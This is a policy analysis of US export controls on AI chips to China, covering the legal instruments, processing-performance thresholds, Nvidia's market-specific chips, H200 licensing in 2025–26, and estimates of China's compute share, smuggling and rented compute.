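# Whether sanctions, export controls and compute restrictions can slow or shape AI development

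## What the interventions are and how their success can be judged

An export control requires a seller to get a government licence before supplying a listed item, software or technology to a given country or user, or for a given use. A sanction restricts dealings with a country, firm or person in order to weaken them or change their conduct. The United States has tightened its export controls on China's semiconductor industry since 2018, and since October 2022 it has openly aimed them at Chinese artificial intelligence. It mainly withholds compute, the processing capacity that developers use to train and run AI models. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), the official purpose is to keep the American lead in advanced chips and AI while slowing China's development of competing capabilities.

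Critics and defenders of this policy agree on more of the facts than their conclusions suggest. They often judge it against different aims, or make different assumptions about what China would have done without it.

### Why governments reach for compute

AI developers need data, algorithms, compute and skilled people. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) compared these inputs as targets for governance, and only compute rated highly on every criterion. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre with a large power supply, which is hard to hide. Chips are physical, so a seller can withhold them, whereas anyone who holds a dataset or a piece of code can copy it. Inspectors can also count chips and look up their speed. Data and algorithms scored low on detectability, and talent scored low on quantifiability.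 These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and Sastry and colleagues concede that their focus on deep learning, an unusually compute-intensive branch of AI, biases the analysis towards finding compute important. They also warn that some specialised models could be dangerous while needing very little compute.

The other attraction is that few firms make the hardware. Nvidia of the United States designs most AI chips. TSMC of Taiwan manufactures them with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. Only ASML of the Netherlands builds these machines. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that sits next to the processor and feeds it data quickly enough. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all of it. Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of data-centre graphics processors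 at over 90 per cent, and TSMC's share of contract manufacturing for the most advanced chips at about 90 per cent in 2020.

*Beyond Chips*, a paper from the American Action Forum think tank, gives more recent figures drawn from Stanford's AI Index. In the last quarter of 2025, Nvidia's chips made up 67 per cent of the world's AI compute capacity, Google's 18 per cent and Amazon's 11 per cent, while the Chinese firm Huawei had a small but growing share. Almost all of the capacity still comes from American designers. Because these figures cover every kind of AI chip, they do not show that Nvidia lost a quarter of its old market.

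New firms cannot enter the market quickly, since EUV machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop. A government that can impose rules on half a dozen firms can therefore affect nearly every serious AI developer. TSMC, ASML and the Korean memory makers are not American, so US officials have put much of their ingenuity into finding ways to apply US rules to them.

### The instruments and the law behind them

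The *Export Control Reform Act of 2018* gives the President the power to control exports. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, exercises that power through the Export Administration Regulations, which set out which goods need a licence and when. The Act's permitted purposes include keeping items out of weapons programmes, preserving American military superiority and carrying out foreign policy, including on human rights. Holding back a rival's commercial AI is not itself a listed purpose, but American officials justify doing so on military grounds, citing China's policy of "military-civil fusion", under which commercial advances are meant to serve the armed forces as well.

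Congress also cautioned in the statute that controls are generally less effective when one country applies them alone to goods that are widely available elsewhere. This helps explain why the choice of item matters so much, and why a control on EUV machines is more likely to work than one on ordinary servers.

BIS can restrict a transaction in several ways, the simplest of which is the item control. BIS describes a product in technical terms on its Commerce Control List, and anyone who ships that product to a covered country needs a licence, whoever the buyer is. For AI chips, the main measure is Total Processing Performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. Chips above the TPP threshold need a licence, which gives designers a reason to aim just below it, where a chip may not need one.

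End-use and end-user controls depend on what the buyer will do with the goods, or on who the buyer is. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*, even an ordinary American-made pump needs a licence if the seller knows that it will go into a Chinese plant making advanced chips. The same section covers certain advanced chips sold to a company headquartered in China, even if the company's data centre is in a third country. The bureau presumes denial for most applications involving Chinese-headquartered buyers, and approval for buyers based in the United States or close partner countries. The Congressional Research Service notes that the "knows" standard limits how far a firm is liable for where its exports end up.

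When BIS puts an organisation on the Entity List, suppliers need a licence to send it specified items. The penalties for ignoring the list can be large. In July 2025 Cadence, an American maker of chip-design software, pleaded guilty and paid about $213 million over sales to a Chinese military university on the list. But the list restricts organisations by name, so a business can escape the controls when a listed company sells it. Huawei sold its Honor business to a Chinese government consortium in November 2020, BIS never listed Honor, and Honor went back to buying foreign technology.

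The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls goods made abroad through the foreign direct product rule. Its *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* sets out two tests, which cover how an item was made and where it is going. For example, a plant in Taiwan needs an American licence to sell an AI chip to a Chinese firm if the chip falls within the controlled class and essential equipment in the plant, including testing machines, derives from specified American technology. This applies even if the chip never enters the United States. Few advanced plants run without such equipment. BIS widened the rule in 2020 to cut off chips made for Huawei and later wrote a version for advanced computing in general.

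BIS can also act without publishing a new rule, by telling a single company in an "is informed" letter that a particular export now needs a licence because the risk of a forbidden use or of diversion (unlawful redirection to a restricted buyer) is too high. It can give this notice orally if written notice follows within two working days. Such a letter is quick to issue and can stay out of public view, but it binds only the company that receives it, and other firms remain under the general rules.

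The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) combines these tools. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the rule that opened the present phase, controlled chips and chipmaking items, restricted supercomputer and chip-factory uses, and extended BIS's controls on foreign-made goods in transactions involving 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List. It also required "U.S. persons", both individuals and companies, to get a licence before supporting certain chip production in China.

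Financial sanctions use separate emergency powers and target money and property. A full blocking sanction freezes a target's assets and bars others from dealing with it. The main financial measure for AI has been milder. President Biden invoked the International Emergency Economic Powers Act in August 2023, and the order that followed restricts American investors from funding Chinese advanced chips and certain kinds of AI, according to WITA's *U.S. Export Controls Against China* (2024). A cap on training compute would apply directly to developers by limiting how much processing they could use to train one model. Sastry and colleagues discuss enforcing such a cap by physically limiting the connections between chips.

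### Four aims, two ways of working

When officials and commentators say that controls should "work", they can mean at least four things: stopping a capability, delaying it, steering development in another direction, or gaining something to bargain with.

Export controls are often described as a way to stop a rival's AI development. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a strategy to choke off China's access to the future of AI and prevent it from obtaining or making alternatives, while still selling it less advanced chips to protect American revenue. Taken literally, that strategy aims to stop China, but the American Action Forum thinks slowing is the realistic goal. Delay should be judged by how many months the controls set the target back and whether the country imposing them made use of that time. Chatham House's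 *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) likewise describes the policy as buying time for American AI, and argues that export controls alone will largely fail to do so.

Steering means influencing what developers build and whose technology they use. For Sastry and colleagues, it could mean directing compute towards beneficial or defensive uses. In the China debate, it has become an argument for selling chips. Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working* reports that supporters of looser controls think sales of older Nvidia chips keep Chinese developers attached to Nvidia's software, whereas a ban would push them towards Huawei's. A rising number of American chips in China therefore counts as a success if the goal is to keep developers on American technology, but as a failure if the goal is to delay them, even when the sales are licensed.

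Another intervention is to use chip exports as leverage in wider negotiations. Carnegie Endowment (2025) described this as one option for the second Trump administration, with Washington making deals with each government separately.

Interventions pursue these aims through denial or coercion. Denial withholds the means to do something and doesn't need the target's consent. Coercion penalizes the target for doing it until the target chooses to stop, so it needs a demand that the target can meet and a believable promise of relief. Efforts to stop or delay an activity normally rely on denial, while bargaining normally relies on coercion. The two methods conflict when one rule has to serve both, because denial works only while the rule stays in force, but bargaining means lifting the rule in exchange for a concession.

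In 2025, BIS told makers of chip-design software that they needed licences to sell to China. It withdrew the requirement in July, after Beijing agreed to resume licensing rare earth magnets for American firms. The restriction worked as a bargaining tool, but it was almost useless as a delay because Chinese chip designers lost access for a few months at most. Even the bargain was slightly less successful than it looks. China had been using its own curbs on such materials as pressure and retaliation against American controls, so removing two recent restrictions mostly put both sides back where they were. According to the Congressional Research Service, some former American officials objected to the whole approach because they saw it as trading national security decisions for commercial concessions or revenue, which past administrations had refused to do.

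Policy since then has not settled on one aim. CEPA's *US Chips and China* describes how the US moved to case-by-case licences for some advanced chips in January 2026, then imposed a 25 per cent tariff on some of them within weeks. Judging whether this combination succeeded requires first deciding what it was meant to achieve.

### Compared with what?

Even if everyone accepts delay as the aim, China's progress in AI since 2022 cannot by itself show whether the controls failed. Nobody expected China to make no progress, and the proper comparison is with the progress it would have made without the controls, which no one can observe.

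A critic writing in Lawfare argues that three years of tightening controls opened no durable gap between the United States and China, and that the gap in fact narrowed. This may well be right, but it does not show whether the controls slowed China, because the gap could have been smaller or larger without them. In an invented example, Chinese models trail American ones by twelve months in 2022 and by six in 2026. If the gap would have vanished without controls, the controls set China back six months. If it would have been nine months, they helped China by three. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) suggests that the rules may indeed be accelerating Chinese AI, because scarcity has pushed engineers there to use limited computing resources more efficiently.

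AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) considers how Chinese chipmaking would have developed without the controls. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, would have received its first EUV machine in 2019 if the Netherlands, under American pressure, had not blocked the sale. The essay argues that SMIC would then have bought many more, that Beijing would have put in more public money, and that SMIC would probably have become the second-largest maker of advanced AI chips after TSMC. The blocked purchase is well established, but each later step is conjecture. There is some support for it from older types of chip, where nobody restricted the relevant tools and Chinese expansion did discourage Western investment.

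The same essay concludes that the controls had not seriously slowed improvement in Chinese AI models, chiefly because Chinese and American models scored about equally on benchmarks by mid-2025. This conclusion rests on a different comparison, between China and the United States. Parity is evidence that the controls did not cripple China, but the essay does not estimate how good Chinese models would have been with unrestricted chips.

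Two other things make it hard to estimate what would have happened without the controls. In 2014, well before the present controls, China adopted a policy of building a world-leading chip industry by 2030, so some of the factories that critics blame on American pressure would exist regardless. Firms also buy ahead when they expect a control. The Congressional Research Service warns that BIS's slow rule-making and temporary licences give Chinese firms time to stockpile, which can make a new rule appear to have little effect in its first year, even if it restricts them later.

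### From a rule to its effect

Since the final comparison cannot be observed, the best available method is to track compute. The real shortfall is the compute that a rule withholds on paper, minus what is regained through leaks and domestic substitution. Leaks occur through diversion, which brings in physical chips, and remote access, which lets a developer rent chips in a data centre abroad. Domestic substitution, the replacement of foreign goods with home-made ones, counts only to the extent that the controls caused it, since chips that China would have made anyway are part of the baseline.

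The usual unit for such totals is the H100-equivalent (H100e), which expresses a stock of mixed chips as the number of Nvidia H100s with the same total peak speed at 8-bit precision. The unit is convenient but somewhat crude because it ignores memory speed. Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, has fewer processing cores than the H100 but fast memory, so its H100e figure understates its value for running finished models.

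For a restriction to slow model development, a chip shortage must also lead to weaker models, and the effect may not be proportional. Training depends on effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. A developer with half the chips and twice the algorithmic efficiency has as much effective compute as before, though a rival that makes the same efficiency gain with all its chips will still be ahead. The shortage may instead limit deployment, leaving a laboratory able to train a good model but unable to serve it to many customers.

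An assessment of these interventions should also count side effects such as lost sales, retaliation, and friction with allies whose firms must obey American rules. The 2018 Act requires officials to keep evaluating how the controls affect American leadership in science and manufacturing, and to apply them in a way that avoids damaging it.

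## Export controls on AI chips and how much compute they withheld

How much compute export controls withhold depends partly on which chips they cover. BIS has repeatedly revised its definition of a controlled chip since October 2022, and Nvidia designed new chips for China to comply with the first two versions. By 2026 the Chinese government was also restricting American chips, so US controls no longer accounted for all of China's shortage.

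### How the threshold works

Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, give the formula for Total Processing Performance as:

TPP = 2 × MAC_TOPS × b

MAC_TOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second, and b is the bit length of the numbers it works on. A multiply-accumulate, the step that neural networks repeat most, is one multiplication followed by one addition. The formula has a factor of 2 because it counts these as two operations. Data sheets usually count both already, so advertised speeds don't need the factor of 2.

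Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, performs 624 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its score is 624 × 8, or 4,992. At 16 bits it runs half as fast and gets the same score. The formula includes the bit length to put different number formats on one scale. If a chip's score differs between formats, the highest counts. The H100 scores about 15,800 and the H20 about 2,370. The formula uses speeds for ordinary dense data and ignores the higher speeds Nvidia advertises for data in which half the numbers are zero.

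In October 2022, BIS set its threshold at a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800, about 4 per cent below that of the A100, the best widely available chip in 2020. The threshold has not changed since, but chips have improved. Del Sozzo and colleagues' ratios imply a TPP of roughly 56,000 for the B300, Nvidia's fastest chip of 2025, which would put the threshold at less than a tenth of the best chip's TPP.

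### The chips Nvidia built around the rules

The October 2022 rule covered chips that were fast enough and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, counting both directions, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022). BIS would normally refuse a licence to export these chips to China. Including link speed made sense because developers split the training of a large model across thousands of chips, which constantly pass partial results to one another. If the links are slow, the processors spend part of their time waiting.

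A chip needed an export licence only if it met both the total processing performance (TPP) and link-speed thresholds. Nvidia reduced the link speed of the A100 and H100, left their processors almost unchanged, and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. It also slowed the H800's 64-bit arithmetic, which matters for scientific simulation but hardly at all for AI. The H800 therefore needed no licence, even though its TPP was more than three times the threshold.

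The rule withheld rather little compute in its first year. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an attempt to count every chip available to Chinese developers, estimates that Chinese customers bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s in the year before BIS closed the gap that allowed these sales. Together these chips were equivalent to about 155,000 H100s, roughly two and a half times the compute China had obtained from A100s in the two years before the controls. Their slower links were a handicap, but engineers could partly work around it. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used a few thousand H800s and changed how the chips shared the work to compensate.

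In October 2023 BIS dropped the link test, so a TPP of 4,800 was enough by itself to bring a chip under the controls. It also began controlling slower chips by performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without this rule, a designer could have split one powerful chip into several smaller ones, each below the limit, for the buyer to combine. In the version that Del Sozzo and colleagues describe, the controls cover chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

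Nvidia responded with the H20, which falls just below the rule's thresholds of 2,400 for TPP and 3.2 for performance density. Its TPP is 2,370, and its die area of about 814 square millimetres gives it a density of about 2.9.

The H20 has only about 15 per cent of the arithmetic speed of the H200, a contemporary chip that Nvidia could not then sell to China. It stayed useful because BIS had not limited the memory speed of finished chips. When a model generates text, which is known as inference, the chip reads many of the model's parameters from memory for each new fragment and does relatively little arithmetic on each one, so memory speed often determines how fast the model runs. ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than the H100 at inference. Chinese buyers took about 1.5 million H20s, equal to only 224,000 H100 equivalents. The October 2023 rule therefore restricted training models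 far more than running them.

### A worldwide rule withdrawn and a ban reversed

In its last days in January 2025, the Biden administration extended chip licensing to most of the world through the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule gave close allies fairly free access, set quotas for most other countries and continued to shut out China. PolicyRisk's *Government Now Controls Who Gets the Smart Robot Brains* describes a presumption of denial for very large orders, and an exception for low-risk destinations if the final recipient certified its compliance. Some orders had to be reported to the Bureau of Industry and Security once they reached a cumulative total processing performance of 253 million, or about 16,000 H100s.

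The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule, two days before most of its requirements were due to apply. Its quotas on chip exports never took effect, so nobody can say how much compute they would have kept from Chinese firms buying through third countries. The older limits on chip exports to China stayed in place.

The administration reversed its policy on the H20 even faster. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the chip to China, which stopped sales, and in July it said it would grant the licences. Chinese authorities then discouraged firms from buying the chip. The research organisation Epoch AI, in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), finds that Huawei overtook Nvidia during this period as China's leading source of AI compute, and attributes the change to the interruption in Nvidia's exports. Epoch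 AI measured compute by the chips' rated speed, which may overstate how well Huawei's chips perform in practice.

### The H200: approved in Washington, held up in Beijing

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, and AMD its comparable MI325X, in return for a 25 per cent payment to the US government, according to JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect in January by replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review.

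Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* gives the ceilings as a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS was now limiting memory speed too, but only loosely. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, about 15,800, and the MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, based on AMD's published speeds. BIS appears to have set the ceilings to fit the products that the President had already agreed to release.

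The US government charges a 25 per cent tariff on H200 chips bound for China when they enter the United States, where they must go first to qualify for easier licence review. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but according to Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), the easier review covers only chips exported from the United States after independent laboratory testing there, while shipments from other countries still face a presumption of denial. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists further conditions, including that a seller's shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half the quantity it ships to American customers for domestic use.

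Allowing exports of the H200 was a large relaxation on paper. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that it cut the ratio between the TPP of the fastest Nvidia chip available in the United States and that of the fastest one Nvidia could export from 23.6 under the 2025 rules to 3.54. They find the same ratio under the 2022 rule, because the H800 matched the H200's TPP. Per dollar spent, the American advantage fell from 5.16 times to 2.57 times. These ratios compare single chips at peak speed, leaving out memory and also quantity, which turned out to matter most.

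Nvidia and AMD asked for permission to send 3.4 million chips to China, and BIS approved nearly 880,000, according to licensing data that a House committee released in November 2026. Alibaba got approval for 75,000 of about 950,000 chips requested, while Tencent got approval for all of its 150,000 (Eastland and Ford, *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*). Suppliers had delivered none of the approved chips by May (Outlook India, *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

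By then Beijing was the main obstacle. It did not want its industry to depend more heavily on American technology, so it made firms obtain import licences as well. The first deliveries came in August, and *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that firms had to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland. In November, a Reuters story on AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. Several large internet companies had received around 10,000 each.

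If the 600,000 figure is right, Beijing was keeping out more compute than China had ever legally bought from foreign suppliers, a total ChinaTalk estimates at about 460,000 H100e. But the figure comes from two unnamed people who spoke to Reuters, and it fits poorly with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation in the quarter that ended in October, and much less in the quarter before. Spread over 600,000 chips, $2.4 billion comes to $4,000 each, but an H200 costs tens of thousands of dollars. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the stockpile as sold, or the stockpile is smaller than Reuters was told.

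On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company was no longer shipping these chips to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. The halt was apparently still in force in early December 2026, when senators questioned Jensen Huang, Nvidia's reinstated chief executive, about smuggled chips. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that two bills to add chip controls have support in both parties.

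### China's share of the world's compute

Published estimates of China's share run from 5 to 14 per cent. Most of the spread comes from what each one counts.

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's leading AI compute at the end of 2025, less than any one of the biggest American cloud companies. The estimate covers Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips owned by mainland customers, but not smuggled chips or compute that Chinese firms rent abroad. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a later estimate, based on customs records and domestic production, of where chips ended up regardless of who owns them. It estimates that about 10 per cent of AI compute since 2022 went to China, including chips made there, and 72 per cent to the United States. The customs records may also include some smuggled servers, since Chinese officials can log the arrival of goods that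 left another country under a false description.

ChinaTalk estimates 2.8 million H100 equivalents, out of a world total that Epoch AI puts at 20 million. ChinaTalk lists each source of compute separately, and its running total comes close to both of Epoch AI's figures before reaching 2.8 million.

| Compute included | Running total (H100e) | Share of 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from Nvidia and AMD, plus Huawei chips | 1.16 million | 6% |
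| Adding other Chinese makers | 1.37 million | 7% |
| Adding smuggled chips | 1.82 million | 9% |
| Adding compute rented abroad | 2.84 million | 14% |

The match in the top row is weak confirmation, because ChinaTalk took its numbers for legal purchases and for Huawei from Epoch AI. The customs-based figure is better evidence because it comes from different data. ChinaTalk also commissioned a separate estimate based on the compute China would need to train and serve its models. That estimate also came to roughly 2.8 million, and the two authors compared results only after finishing.

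These numbers are all imprecise. ChinaTalk's 90 per cent range runs from 1.8 million to 4.8 million H100e, and it calls rented compute the "mother of all uncertainties". Its figure for Chinese-made chips also relies on specifications that few outsiders have tested. Even the top of the range would be less than a quarter of the world total.

### Missing chips or missing money

China's share before October 2022 would help show whether the controls caused this small share. Epoch AI says the share has fallen over time, but its announcement gives no starting figure. Nvidia's sales are a rough substitute. In November 2023 Kress, then the chief financial officer, said that China and other destinations under the new controls had recently brought in 20 to 25 per cent of the company's data-centre revenue. Eastland and Ford calculate that the newly licensed sales to China made up about 2.2 per cent in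 the quarter to October 2026. The comparison is loose, because the older figure includes other countries and the newer one leaves out whatever Nvidia sells to China without a licence. Even so, a fall this large is hard to explain without the combined restrictions of the American and Chinese governments.

By ChinaTalk's count, about 85 per cent of all the foreign compute that China has legally bought arrived after the controls began. China's share fell because American companies bought far more, and some of that gap would have opened without the controls. Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 per cent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, so they would probably not have matched American spending on data centres even with a free choice of chips. But the revenue gap is partly a result of the compute gap, since a firm short of chips cannot serve as many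 paying customers.

There is direct evidence that Chinese firms wanted more AI chips than they could get. According to AsiaOne, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China by the end of October 2026, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered over 3 million RTX Pro 5500 cards, a weaker Nvidia product that complies with the export rules, at list prices totaling more than $35 billion. Firms would not pay triple for H200 servers, or spend that much on weaker cards, if money were their only constraint.

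The licence applications allow a rough estimate of how much more compute China would have had with free access to chips. If it had received all 3.4 million chips on top of the 2.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk estimates it had, and nothing else had changed, its share of the world's AI compute would have risen from 14 to about 27 per cent. This probably overstates the gain from a single year of open sales, because applicants may ask for more than they expect to buy and American firms kept adding chips throughout 2026. But it also leaves out what China would have bought from 2023 to 2025. The evidence doesn't support exact figures, but with free access to chips China might have had around twice its present share and would still have been well behind the United States.

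### Whether to sell China older chips

Kessler defended the January 2026 rule by arguing that controlled H200 sales would strengthen the "American technology ecosystem". Huang had long argued that shutting American chipmakers out of China helps their Chinese competitors, and Brookings' point about scarcity and efficiency also supports selling. Some Chinese analysts expect the effect Huang describes. One told Global Times, a state newspaper, that a long halt in H200 shipments could speed up the move to domestic processors. Another said those processors can already handle many inference tasks.

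Opponents reply that the H200 is old only by American standards. The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026) reports that Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, told a House committee the sales would "supercharge" China's military modernisation. Chris McGuire, a former US official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, objected that over 30 per cent of the approved chips were for companies that the Pentagon lists as linked to China's military. That is true of the current list, but when BIS approved the sales, Tencent, with about 17 per cent of the chips, was the only one of the four companies formally on it. The Pentagon had briefly added the other three in February before withdrawing the list, so officials had at least some warning.

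Much of the disagreement is about whether an imported H200 replaces a Chinese chip or is added to it. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that Huawei can make only a small fraction of what Nvidia makes. If Chinese factories sell everything they produce regardless of imports, each H200 sold to China adds compute and undoes part of the delay that the controls were meant to cause. Huang's argument holds only if imports take customers and money away from Huawei.

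Beijing's conduct in 2026 supports the opponents on this point. In July, officials told firms that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training and should prioritise Chinese processors for inference, according to a report in The Information cited by AsiaOne. A government that reserves most of its market for domestic chips can import American ones without much harm to its own industry. The policy also kept the extra compute small, so the H200 sales did less damage to the controls than Pottinger feared. The RTX Pro 5500 orders give Huang's side more support, because they suggest that China's largest AI companies still want to build on Nvidia's hardware and software when both governments let them.

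## Smuggled chips and rented compute

A Chinese developer who cannot legally buy a controlled chip can still buy a smuggled one inside China or rent time on one in a data centre abroad. ChinaTalk estimates that the roughly 450,000 smuggled H100-equivalents and 1 million rented ones make up just over half of the compute available to Chinese developers. Nobody has counted either directly, so both figures come from models whose results depend heavily on a few assumptions.

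### Estimating smuggling from both ends

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the most detailed public model, gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's compute, excluding what it rents abroad. Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways, from chips that left legitimate supply chains and from sales on China's grey market. The two estimates should roughly agree, because nearly every smuggled chip passes through both stages.

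The diversion estimate starts with public allegations from indictments and news investigations in 2024 and 2025. These allegations cover about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100 equivalents. Two cases account for nearly 90% of that compute.

The larger case involves servers made by Supermicro, an American company. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people, who are presumed innocent, over an alleged scheme to divert the servers to China through an intermediary. Epoch AI lists the case at about 141,000 H100e, which covers everything the intermediary bought, some $2.5 billion of servers. But prosecutors value the servers allegedly diverted to China within a few weeks of spring 2025 at only about $510 million, and Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China* warns against confusing the two sums. Prosecutors also allege that most of the intermediary's servers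 ended up in China, so Epoch AI assumes a value between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion in its model.

The other large case is Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company with chips in Malaysian data centres. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, while Nvidia's catalogue of the company's sites listed about 86,000. Epoch AI treats the missing 50,000, equivalent to about 111,000 H100s, as possibly diverted, and assumes that anywhere from none to all of them reached China. This inventory gap is much weaker evidence than an indictment. Malaysia's prime minister said in November 2026 that there was no indication Megaspeed had moved chips out of the country, but The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling* reports that the trade ministry has not cleared the company. Singapore is still investigating.

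Epoch AI then discounts the allegations by about 20 per cent, because some will be false or exaggerated, and divides the result by the share of smuggling that becomes public. It assumes that this share is between 10 and 80 per cent (a footnote gives 60 as the upper end), with a median of about 25 per cent. Nobody has measured the share for chips, so Epoch AI drew partly on figures for tax evasion and corporate fraud, reasoning that investigators who catch a repeat offender also learn about earlier shipments.

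In a simplified version of the calculation, varying the guessed detection rate alone can produce nearly the whole range of Epoch AI's estimate. Three-quarters of the Supermicro figure, half of the Megaspeed figure and all of the smaller cases come to about 190,000 H100e, or 153,000 after the discount. Dividing 153,000 by a detection rate of 25 per cent gives about 610,000, while a rate of 10 per cent gives 1.5 million and 80 per cent gives 190,000. Epoch AI's full simulation has a median of about 530,000 and an interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

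The estimate also depends on the two big cases. If only the $510 million of Supermicro servers reached China and none of Megaspeed's chips did, the same calculation with a 25 per cent detection rate gives a little under 200,000.

Epoch AI's resale estimate multiplies the number of grey-market sellers by the number of chips each one sells. It assumes between 38 and 150 sellers in 2024 and between 20 and 200 in 2025, when journalists published fewer counts. Each seller typically sells about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. Epoch AI allowed for larger volumes in the months of 2025 when Washington had stopped sales of the H20, because the Financial Times reported that one seller moved almost $400 million of chips in that period. Some buyers import chips without a broker, so Epoch AI scaled the total up, assuming that brokers handle about 82 per cent of smuggled chips. The resale estimate is about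 700,000 H100e, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch AI averaged the two estimates, giving more weight to the diversion estimate because indictments contain specific quantities. Averaging made the final interval narrower than either original, and it is probably too narrow. Both estimates use some of the same cases and rely on the same kind of newspaper investigation, so a reporting error could push them in the same direction.

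### Checking the estimate against other evidence

Two earlier estimates are lower. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. ChinaTalk started from that figure and added an estimate for 2025. Epoch AI compares the medians as follows.

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100e |
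|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 |
| ChinaTalk, using CNAS for 2024 | 2024–25 | 378,000 | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024–25 | 466,000 | 663,000 |

Epoch AI's chip count is about 23 per cent above ChinaTalk's, but its compute figure is 47 per cent higher. Most of the disagreement is therefore about which chips the smugglers carried. Epoch AI thinks about half of those smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, Nvidia's newer and much faster generation, whereas ChinaTalk assumed more H100s. The general agreement between the three estimates is not strong confirmation, since ChinaTalk built on the CNAS estimate and Epoch AI borrowed much of its resale method from CNAS.

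Customs data offer a more independent check, one that doesn't depend on a guessed detection rate. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz's analysis for Epoch AI, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the ratio of dollars to compute in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion gap would be about 180,000 H100e, which is plausible for a single route. But some of the servers may contain no controlled chips, and two countries' trade statistics can disagree for innocent reasons, such as different ways of recording goods that pass through a free-trade zone.

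The physical evidence is firmer but much smaller in scale. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia from 2023 to 2025, worth $13.4 million in total. Malaysian customs officers seized 72 servers in June 2026 and another 30 in October (Associated Press, *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls*, 2026). In November the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte confirmed that it had sent a Malaysian customer a rack of 72 Blackwell chips that was later found in a Shanghai data centre. Gigabyte said it had obtained the export permits and signed agreements barring resale to restricted destinations (The Rakyat Post, *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia*, 2026).

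At eight chips per server, all of this probably comes to fewer than 2,000 chips. It shows that smuggling happens and reaches the newest hardware, but it is almost no help in estimating how many chips are smuggled in total.

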